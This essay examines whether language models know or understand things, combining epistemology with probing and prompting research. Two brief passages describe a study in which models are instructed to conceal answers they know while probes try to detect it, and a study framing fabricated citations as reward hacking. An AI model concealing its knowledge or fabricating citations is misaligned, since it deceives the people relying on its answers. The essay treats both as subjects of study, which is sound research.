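Philosophers have long asked similar questions about people. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which gives 16 square feet when he needs 8. Then he suggests sides of three feet, which gives 9. Socrates draws the diagonals and asks more questions, and the boy agrees that the square built on the diagonal has the right area.

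Socrates says he has taught the boy nothing and has only drawn out the boy's own opinions. He compares the boy's true opinions to a dream, and says they will become knowledge only if someone asks the boy about the same things many times and in many ways. Later in the dialogue he adds that true opinions become knowledge when a person ties them down by working out the reason why. So Plato distinguishes getting a right answer out of someone with one line of questioning from finding that they know it. An obvious objection to the claim that Socrates taught nothing is that he drew the diagonals himself.

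Colin Radford's case, in *Knowledge—by Examples* (1966), supports attributing knowledge more generously. Jean is certain he knows no English history. When an acquaintance quizzes him, he gets several things wrong but gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I, thinking he is guessing. He had once learned some of these dates and had forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date, although he wasn't sure of it and believed he didn't know it.

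If Radford is right, a question can bring out knowledge that a person sincerely denies having. A model's reply of "I don't know" would then not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. But Radford's conclusion depends on where Jean's answer came from. A lucky guess of 1603 by someone who had never learned the date would not be knowledge.

### When "some prompt works" is too easy

If one success under some prompt were enough for knowledge, almost any system would know almost anything. Harding and Sharadin make this point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random. It could produce any answer that a language model can produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would give a particular two-token answer once in 2.5 billion attempts on average.

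Requiring a reasonable success rate rules UNIFORM out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model solves above a minimum rate from tasks on which success is practically impossible, so that lucky guesses don't count as capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires performance to exceed a baseline on average over questions and prompts, and to survive small changes in wording. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or similar methods can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends looking for patterns of failure over groups of similar questions, because one wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or a marking error.

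But a high success rate isn't enough either. Harding and Sharadin's instruction to output 57 contains the answer to only one sum, but a tester could write a program that works out each sum and puts the total in the instruction. The model would then score close to 100% on addition with a single prompting strategy, even though the program did all the adding. Harding and Sharadin also imagine telling the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, in which case a reply of 57 would be right only by coincidence.

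### Harding and Sharadin's reply

Their solution adapts an old idea about human abilities, which is that someone can do a thing if they would succeed were they to try. For models, they propose the following, where the conditions include the prompting strategy and the sampling settings:

A model can do a task if and only if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across questions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that task.

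They call an output of this kind "trying", as a convenient label that doesn't imply intentions. An explanation is good if it predicts what the model would output in different circumstances, which leads to a perturbation test with two parts. An output counts as trying to do X if

1. it changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to X; and
2. it stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to X.

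Suppose a model replies 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its reply should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay at 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following an instruction to output 57 will fail the first test if the tester changes only the question. A model producing random numbers between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second test, because its answer is likely to change when the question is reworded.

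The tester can also check the rival explanation that the model is repeating a number on request. If it is, changing the 57 in the instruction should change the reply, but replacing "output" with "say" should not.

A model can try to do a task without succeeding. A model that never carried when adding would answer 27 + 35 with 52 and 28 + 35 with 53, however the tester worded the questions. It would pass both parts of the test and still be bad at addition.

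Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model and record the outputs.
4. Use a test fixed in advance, such as the perturbation test, to discard outputs that don't count as trying.
5. Count the model as able to do the task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. If there is no such set, count it as unable.

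Step 4 discards questions, so testers need to report how many remain. Suppose a tester asks 200 addition questions with each of two prompts. With the first prompt, 190 outputs count as trying and 180 of those are right, which is 95%. With the second, only 10 count as trying and all 10 are right. The second prompt has the higher success rate, but Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on so few questions. Gwern's asymmetry also applies to step 5, because a tester can check only some of the possible conditions.

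The analysis helps explain why different prompts work. Few-shot examples can make a model more likely to try the intended task, as they seem to have done for French translation. Chain-of-thought prompting makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison of two models may need a different prompt for each, since the same prompt can limit one model's performance more than the other's. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but accept success after very light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original.

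Training a model to refuse harmful requests raises one difficulty. Such training usually makes the model try less often without removing the ability. But if it worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model produce hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible fix, which is to require that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

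They also admit that the perturbation test doesn't work for every task. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the right output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. It can also be unclear how much a tester must reword a question before memorization stops being a plausible explanation for a correct answer. And no test of outputs can distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. Their example is understanding what words mean and being sensitive to which words occur together. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to examine and change the model's internal states to find out what it is doing.

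## The view that a model knows what its internal states encode

A third view is that a model knows whatever its internal states encode, even if no reply ever shows it. People often know things they don't say. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can't produce it, but may pick it out of a list at once. (Some people go further and hold that understanding a topic consists in having the right internal model of it.)

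Decoding, the step in which software picks the tokens, is one reason to expect such a gap in language models. At a temperature of zero, a right answer with a probability of 39% never appears if a wrong one has 40%. Training can also create a gap if the model learns to agree with whatever it reads, to say "unsure" too readily, or to continue careless text with more mistakes, as Codex did with buggy code.

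### Right answers among the top few tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. To find out how common this is, they looked for the right answer among the k most probable tokens:

Hits@k = questions with the right answer among the top k tokens / all questions

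On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's top token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time. One of its top five tokens matched 37% to 48% of the time, depending on how well known the subject was. (The main text gives 57.9% for the top five, which doesn't agree with the detailed results.) One of its top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, matched close to 90% of the time.

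These figures probably exaggerate what the model knows. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". A model that knows only that the answer is a city in Washington could also reach Olympia by listing the state's cities.

A second experiment is more convincing because the model had to produce a whole answer. The prompt had allowed the reply "unsure", so Tao and colleagues blocked it and other empty replies, and let the model continue from its next most likely token. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. Some models can therefore produce correct answers that they don't give when empty replies are allowed, but far fewer such answers than the top-100 figures suggest.

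### A definition of hidden knowledge

Token probabilities are still part of a model's output, so researchers who want to look further inside use probes. Burns and colleagues (2022) found a way to separate true statements from false ones using only internal states, without labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues (2024) reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the Burns method and another early probe failed to generalize in very basic ways. Probe results are also hard to interpret, because a probe that flags a false statement may only be detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can be rightly uncertain about one answer without knowing the correct one.

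Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dealt with this by defining knowledge as the ability to rank answers to the same question. They start with a set of correct answers, which may be different wordings of one name, and a set of plausible incorrect ones. A scoring method S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge on question q, according to S, is

K(q) = pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

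If there are several ways to ask for the same fact, K for the fact is the average over those wordings. According to S, the model knows the fact perfectly if K is 1.

An external scoring method can use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. An internal one can also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal method,

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external method) + Δ

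where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

Suppose the question is the capital of Washington state, with two correct answers and three incorrect ones. The scores in the table are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Olympia | Yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Spokane | No | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Tacoma | No | 0.05 | 0.40 |
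| The city of Olympia | Yes | 0.001 | 0.35 |

There are six pairs. By probability, "Olympia" ranks above Spokane and Tacoma, and "The city of Olympia" ranks above none of the incorrect answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By the probe's scores, "Olympia" ranks above all three incorrect answers and "The city of Olympia" ranks above Seattle and Spokane, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. If the averages over many questions looked like this, and no other external method did better, the model would have hidden knowledge.

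One question in the experiment was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking answers by probability put three of eight pairs in the right order, while the probe ordered all eight correctly. But the probe's scores estimate the chance that an answer is correct, and its highest, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer, including the right ones. K measures only whether the order is right, so perfect knowledge in this sense doesn't require the probe to be confident.

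### What the experiment found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Such facts are hard to guess and usually have a single right answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the right answer if it had not come up. Another model marked the answers, and was more than 99% accurate when checked by hand.

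The researchers tried three external methods: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. They trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew anything about the question rather than which answer was right.

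The probe had a higher average K than any of the external methods for every model and every type of question. Its average lead was 40% in relative terms, as with a K of 0.7 compared to 0.5. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked to judge answers. Llama could recognize answers that it rarely wrote, and the external methods detected most of that ability.

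In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% when the count also required that the answer's probability be below 1% and that no sample contain a correct answer in any wording. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random ranking would put one right answer ahead of 100 wrong ones in only about 1 in 101 questions. The probe also could not have succeeded by favouring answers the model was likely to write, since the model practically never wrote these.

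Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the final reply from the 1,000 samples. This raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for the model's ordinary answer, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but nobody can get that further gain this way in practice, because adding the right answer requires already knowing it.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

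A probe learns from labelled examples, so the probe, rather than the model, may be working out the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. Their probes used the internal states of an older language model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, each word instead gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them.

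selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have memorized most of what it needed for the real task. Control tasks remain a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

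*Inside-Out* used a linear probe and kept the test facts out of its training, so the probe can't have memorized the answers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a similar control in a related experiment. They took factual questions on which the model's first token was wrong and tried to read the right first token from its middle layers. They counted it as readable if it outscored all of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. Across eight models, a trained probe read the right token in 27% to 31% of failures. A probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight rivals.

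So the states did contain information about answers that the models failed to give. But Ruscio and Thompson also read the states with two other methods, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether a fact counts as encoded depends a good deal on the method used to look for it.

Another worry is that a probe may be detecting how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's states mostly did as well as probes that read the model's own, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where the models differed, probes that read the model's own states did about 5% better on facts and no better in mathematics. The overall pattern also held for a larger model, Qwen3 32B.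 This criticism has less force against *Inside-Out*, whose probe had to rank answers to a single question, because the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

The answers themselves may contain clues, however. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) trained a probe to tell whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Its score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid case is rated higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so it could often detect a false conclusion from its wording alone. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them. The equivalent check for *Inside-Out* would be to run the probe on the answers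 without the questions. If it still scored the right ones higher, it would be responding to something like how familiar a name looks.

### Readings that depend on topic and wording

The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on the same four types of question it was tested on, so its success is weak evidence that models have a general internal signal for truth. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests for such a signal. A probe trained on true and false statements reached an AUC of 0.947 on new statements, but it was no better at telling fabricated citations from real ones than a probe that used no labels. A new probe trained on citations scored 0.895 on the hardest cases, where a probe for question difficulty scored 0.530. The model's states contained information about which citations were fake, but not in the form the probe trained on statements had learned to detect.

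*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers one reason for such failures: internal states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has stored, so an error that comes from a strong association can look the same internally as a correct fact. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 seems to be such an error, but the probe ranked it below both correct answers, so at least some of these errors can be distinguished from correct ones.

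Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, rearranged their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. These changes made it harder to use the models' internal states to tell the true statements from the false ones. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so they attribute this to the states rather than to probes that had learned from the wrong examples. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they compared, was the least robust. Statements built from questions that a model had answered correctly were no more robust than the rest.

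This matters for *Inside-Out* because its definition averages over every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one to save computing time. With more wordings, the internal scores might well have been lower. The gap wouldn't necessarily have shrunk, because in one of Haller and colleagues' comparisons, on Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model whether a statement was true became unreliable faster than probing did.

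### Is the knowledge missing from the output?

Even a sound probe doesn't prove that knowledge is hidden, because the output probabilities may contain the same information. For example, Villuri and colleagues asked their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%, though the probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly.

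The model's score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", which is why it always answered yes, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by this gap gave an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any access to the internal states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, mainly by shifting the scores so that a cutoff of zero worked.

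On this task the probe did only slightly better than the output scores, and the difference shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

But a badly placed cutoff can't explain the result of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and moving a cutoff doesn't change that order. Gekhman and colleagues also tested a comparable external method, asking the models to judge each answer, and the probe still did better. The difference may come from the tasks, since checking a logical argument with all the premises in view is unlike remembering who published a record.

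But the best of the three external methods in *Inside-Out* may have been weaker than it needed to be. It asked models to judge answers by replying "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the order of the scores almost reversed in one setting, and a model that had done very well with the words got an AUC of 0.03. The order clearly didn't reverse in *Inside-Out*, since judging was the best external method there, but a different format might have brought out more knowledge. The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, and the experiment tried only three. As with prompts, showing that knowledge can't be reached from outside requires ruling out methods that nobody has tried.

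### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model's internal states can encode information that doesn't affect its answers. Researchers test whether the information has an effect by altering the states and checking whether the output changes, as Matsutani and colleagues did when they erased the layout of the fruit grid.

Ruscio and Thompson did this for facts. In cases where they could read the right answer from a middle layer, they removed the part of the state they were reading. The right answer's score fell by 1.4 to 3.5 relative to the wrong answer's, on a logarithmic scale. Removing a random part of the same size changed the relative score by less than 0.1. This suggests that the information was contributing to the output, although too weakly to make the model answer correctly. Ruscio and Thompson say they still need to verify how they selected the cases.

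They also adjusted the final internal state until the right answer's first token had the level of support typical of the model's successes. The model then chose that token in 83% to 92% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with under 1% after a random change of the same size. It completed the whole answer correctly in only 30% to 38% of those cases.

The experiment shows what it takes to make a model begin a particular answer, and a model can be made to begin an answer it doesn't know. The results therefore don't prove that the facts were there all along and needed only a push. The researchers had to know the right answer to decide which way to push. And among failures that started equally far from success, the push worked less often on facts the researchers could read than on facts they couldn't.

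Models that conceal what they know provide stronger evidence. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to hide answers they knew. One probe had a seemingly excellent score of 0.985, but it fell to chance in a test that separated what the model recognized from what it was about to say, because it had only been detecting the upcoming output. A second method, which compared the answer options with one another, passed that test. The researchers then strengthened its signal on a wrong option to see whether the model would choose that option, and concluded that the signal influences the answer.

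### Does recognizing an answer amount to knowing it?

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the model's states favour the right answer once somebody has supplied it. When Gekhman and colleagues scored "Volvo Buses", they first put those words into the model, which had not produced them in 1,000 attempts. Exams for people differ on whether this kind of ability counts. A candidate who can recognize the right answer but not produce it gets full marks on a multiple-choice exam and none on an oral exam.

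Gekhman and colleagues draw the same comparison with human memory, and they have a reasonable case for calling this knowledge. A model can't rank the right spouse or publisher above many plausible alternatives unless it has retained something about that fact from training. This matters most to someone who worries that a model may contain private information, because a later prompt or a little fine-tuning might bring the information out. It matters less to someone who asks a question and gets the wrong answer. Researchers can also avoid the issue by testing storage in other ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), for instance, counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete the text that states it.

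Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard for counting an internal state as something like a belief. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should match the facts, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across topics and affect what the model does. *Inside-Out* provides good evidence of accuracy on four kinds of fact. The interventions give some evidence of use. The probe that failed on citations is evidence against uniformity, at least for the signal it had learned to detect.

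*Inside-Out* deliberately omits coherence as a condition. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is in France, but K treats each fact separately. A model could have a K of 1 for the fact that Paris is the capital of France and still rank Germany above France when asked which country Paris is in.

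## The view that understanding needs connected knowledge that can be put to new uses

A model could pass every test of single facts and still be unable to tell how those facts are related. On a fourth view, such a model knows things without understanding them. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives an example. All the gauges in his car go dead, and his mechanic says the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm has every reason to believe this, but he can't see how a bad switch could have that effect, so he doesn't understand why the gauges are dead.

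Knowing more facts may not lead to understanding. A student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem has to be true.

### Grasping how one thing depends on another

Philosophers usually call the missing element "grasping", a metaphor that needs explaining. Grimm draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who connects grasping with the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands why the gauges are dead can say what would happen if the switch worked, or whether a flat battery would look the same from the driver's seat.

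Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses an example by Alison Hills in which someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods. The example assumes that this is true. This person may have no idea what to say when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Testers give a language model a similar test when they change the errand at the car wash so that the car is no longer needed.

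Grimm counts a grasp of any such dependence as understanding, whether or not it is causal. For example, a painting may be beautiful because of its composition of colours, and Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, though his death did not physically act on her.

Grimm also thinks that understanding comes in degrees. Duncan Pritchard had described a child who hears from the fire chief that faulty wiring burned down his house. Pritchard concluded that the child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies that if the child grasps that the house would have survived with sound wiring, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Similarly, most people know that chopping onions makes their eyes water, but only some know which sulphur compounds are responsible. If understanding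 required the chemistry, someone could also demand the physics behind it, and hardly anyone would understand anything. A test based on Grimm's view would therefore measure how wide a range of what-if questions a model can answer, instead of giving a single pass or fail.

### Whether understanding must be true

Suppose your refrigerator has stopped working, and you see that it's unplugged and conclude that this is why it stopped. In fact it had short-circuited, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. Your explanation is coherent and feels like understanding, but Grimm says you don't understand why the refrigerator stopped, because your explanation is false.

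Catherine Elgin rejects the requirement of truth, at least for understanding whole subjects. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin argues that to understand a topic is to endorse, on reflection, a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports inferences about the topic. Parts of the network can be false. For example, the gas law pV = nRT ignores the attraction that exists between all molecules. Biologists model the rise and fall of predator and prey populations with a pair of equations that leaves out how any particular species breeds. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) points out that the same equations fit cheetahs and gazelles, starfish and molluscs, and predatory lenders and their borrowers, and that a full account of each pair would obscure the pattern they share.

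Michael Strevens agrees that such inaccuracies are legitimate, because they concern things that make no difference to what scientists want to explain. But he considers the predator-prey equations incomplete until someone adds the mechanism. Elgin thinks that leaving the mechanism out reveals the pattern, so the inaccuracy is helpful and not merely harmless. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strict requirement of truth against Elgin's arguments.

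The dispute affects how to mark a model's answers. If a model predicts that a hammer and a feather dropped together will land at the same time, the prediction is wrong for an ordinary room, but the model may be applying a sound idealization that leaves out air resistance. A tester could find out by asking what would happen on the Moon, and then what difference the air makes.

### Whether it matters how someone came to understand

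Jonathan Kvanvig, another philosopher who separates understanding from knowledge, accepts that the beliefs must be true but denies that their origin matters. In his example, a reader happens to pick up the one accurate book on the Comanches among many that are full of errors, and learns from it why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Many philosophers would say she doesn't know these things, because she could so easily have ended up with false beliefs. Kvanvig says she still understands them, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they explain one another.

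Grimm argues that our judgements about knowledge and understanding move together in such cases. If we focus on the careful historian who wrote the book, we tend to credit the reader with both, but with neither if we learn that she had just read 20 worthless books on other subjects and believed every word. In another of his cases, somebody slips Albert a drug that makes him hallucinate his dog bumping into a table and knocking over a vase. By coincidence, the dog is doing exactly that in front of him. Albert has true beliefs and connects them correctly, but it seems wrong to say that he understands why the vase fell.

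Language models learn from text that mixes careful history with nonsense, so the disagreement between Kvanvig and Grimm applies to them. On Kvanvig's view, a tester can ignore the training text and check only whether the model's information is true and well connected, while on Grimm's, the tester also needs to know whether the model acquired that information in a way that tends to lead to the truth.

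### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues put these and other ideas into one framework. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as an internal representation of the topic, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system can do. (A "model" here is something a language model might contain.) Either kind of account can add a requirement about causal history, as Grimm's does, or about conscious experience.

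They compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of past measurements. EQUATION works out the distance from a formula, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time:

d = ½ × g × t²

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION's formula gets some answers wrong because it ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's measurements include the effects of air resistance.

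Suppose LOOK-UP has entries for whole seconds only. EQUATION gives 44.1 metres for a fall of 3 seconds, and if the air slowed the real object a little, LOOK-UP's figure will be closer to the actual distance. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while LOOK-UP has no answer. Which system understands falling objects better depends on the account of understanding.

| Account | Favours | Why |
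|---|---|---|
| Ability, measured by this test alone | LOOK-UP | It scores 83% against 76% |
| Ability, including new cases | EQUATION | It can handle times that are not on the list |
| Internal model | EQUATION | It represents how distance depends on time |
| Either account plus causal history | Depends on the history | LOOK-UP's entries may come from real falls, but they cover a narrow topic |
| Either account plus experience | Neither | The example says nothing about experience |

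So someone who defines understanding by ability doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP, because they can say the test was too narrow. Elgin could add that EQUATION's lower score comes from the same simplification that makes the general pattern visible.

Both main accounts of understanding have difficulties. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they commonly misapplied it, which counts against accounts that consider only internal representations. Accounts based on ability have to explain how a limited set of successes justifies a general claim of understanding. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? More tests can narrow this down, but the general claim will still go beyond them, which is one reason to examine internal representations too.

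The case for causal history is easiest to see with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The system has never met a second patient, Alex B., but she is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Many people would say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. Its internal states and abilities can't explain that judgement, because they would be identical whichever of them it had talked to.

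Experience seems most relevant to understanding other people. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the daughter hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience may only be how people acquire the right internal model, in which case understanding consists of having that model. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so a requirement for it is hard to apply to any machine.

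### What a test score is evidence of

LOOK-UP and EQUATION also show why it matters whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. Two scientists can agree on the 83% and the 76% and still disagree about which system understands more. Further scores won't settle this if one of them thinks that understanding consists in an internal model, because even a very good performance test would only add indirect evidence. Someone who defines understanding by ability would instead treat a probe reading as indirect evidence, since it gives at most a reason to expect success on untried cases.

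A test score that is good evidence of understanding in people may not be good evidence of it in machines. When a law student does well on the bar exam, we infer that they understand the law, because people who pass usually have relevant experience and can apply what they know to new cases. A language model with the same score has no experience of legal practice, and it may lack the general ability that the score indicates in students. The score may still be good evidence that the model understands the law, but that claim needs separate support.

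We also need to be clear about which system the evidence concerns. Chen and colleagues distinguish two questions about cases where a person uses prompts to guide GPT-4 through logic problems. One is whether GPT-4 understands the problems with that guidance, and the other is whether GPT-4 and the person understand them as a unit. We ask both kinds of question about people. A graduate may understand first-order logic using pencil and paper, and the scientific community may understand something that no one member does. If the pair understands logic problems, it doesn't follow that GPT-4 does.

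Which description fits depends partly on what the prompt contains. Jo's four-part instruction would suit almost any problem, so it makes sense to credit the model with the answer to the car wash riddle. But when a program puts the total of each sum in the prompt, only the program and model together can add.

### Beliefs that fit with what follows from them

The demand for connected knowledge can apply to a single fact as well. Can a model know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami? Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, raise this question and compare five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, adapted to language models:

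- **True belief.** The statement is true, and the model believes it along with everything that follows from it.
- **Justified true belief.** The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for the belief.
- **Knowledge as basic.** Knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other parts. A model knows whatever is in its store of knowledge.
- **Intellectual virtue.** The statement is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at the truth.
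- **Practical knowledge.** The model believes the statement, and this leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

To believe a statement, in the simplest sense, is to give it high confidence compared with its alternatives. The definition based on true belief needs something stronger. A model M has a belief in this stronger sense, written belief⁺, under these conditions:

M believes⁺ p if and only if

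1. M believes p;
2. M believes every q that follows from p; and
3. M believes no q that implies that p is false.

Fierro and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, and that they have fur, as mammals do. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Those last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed condition 3 and didn't count as knowing the statement.

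The verdict seems harsh, because many people who know that platypuses are mammals would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they normally don't. When the researchers asked Llama 3 to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it described monotremes, the group that platypuses belong to, as mammals that lay eggs. The contradiction may therefore have come from a short answer to a general question. A test of coherence needs several wordings, just as a test of single facts does. Condition 2 is also too strict for any person to meet, because it would require someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

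The practical definition relaxes both conditions: it covers only relevant consequences and allows some exceptions. Under this definition, Llama 3 did know that platypuses are mammals, because most mammals don't lay eggs. It also knew this under the definition based on justification, since the reasons in its step-by-step explanation were correct. The same replies therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the model knows a simple fact, depending on the definition.

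Each definition leads to a different test. For true belief, the tester samples many statements that follow from the original one and looks for contradictions. For practical knowledge, the tester does the same with relevant statements and accepts a high success rate. For justified belief, the tester either traces the answer to training text that clearly states it or checks the reasoning the model gives. Intellectual virtue is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing the answer to its training text, then using a probe to check whether the model can distinguish reliable from unreliable text. They advise against treating knowledge as basic because, on the simplest reading, a model would then know whatever it said.

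They also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on virtue was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. The groups split on the definition based on true belief, with 49% of philosophers disagreeing and 52% of computer scientists agreeing. The two groups differed even more on whether language models have knowledge.

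| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have knowledge in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The respondents were small groups of volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The answers about knowledge "now" concern the models of 2024. Some of the disagreement about definitions may come from the wording of the questionnaire, which left out that true belief in this sense requires believing what follows from it, and used the word "useful" for practical knowledge.

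### Arguments that no answers are enough

All these tests assume that good enough answers, perhaps along with some evidence from inside the model, would justify crediting it with knowledge or understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend that as a reasonable starting point in *Deflating Deflationism*. They cite Stevan Harnad's remark that nobody would need to see a lifelong pen pal to conclude that the pen pal had a mind. If a machine wrote equally good letters, it would be arbitrary to conclude otherwise just because it was a machine. They accept that later evidence could overturn the conclusion. Three well-known arguments are meant to show that drawing that conclusion at all would be a mistake.

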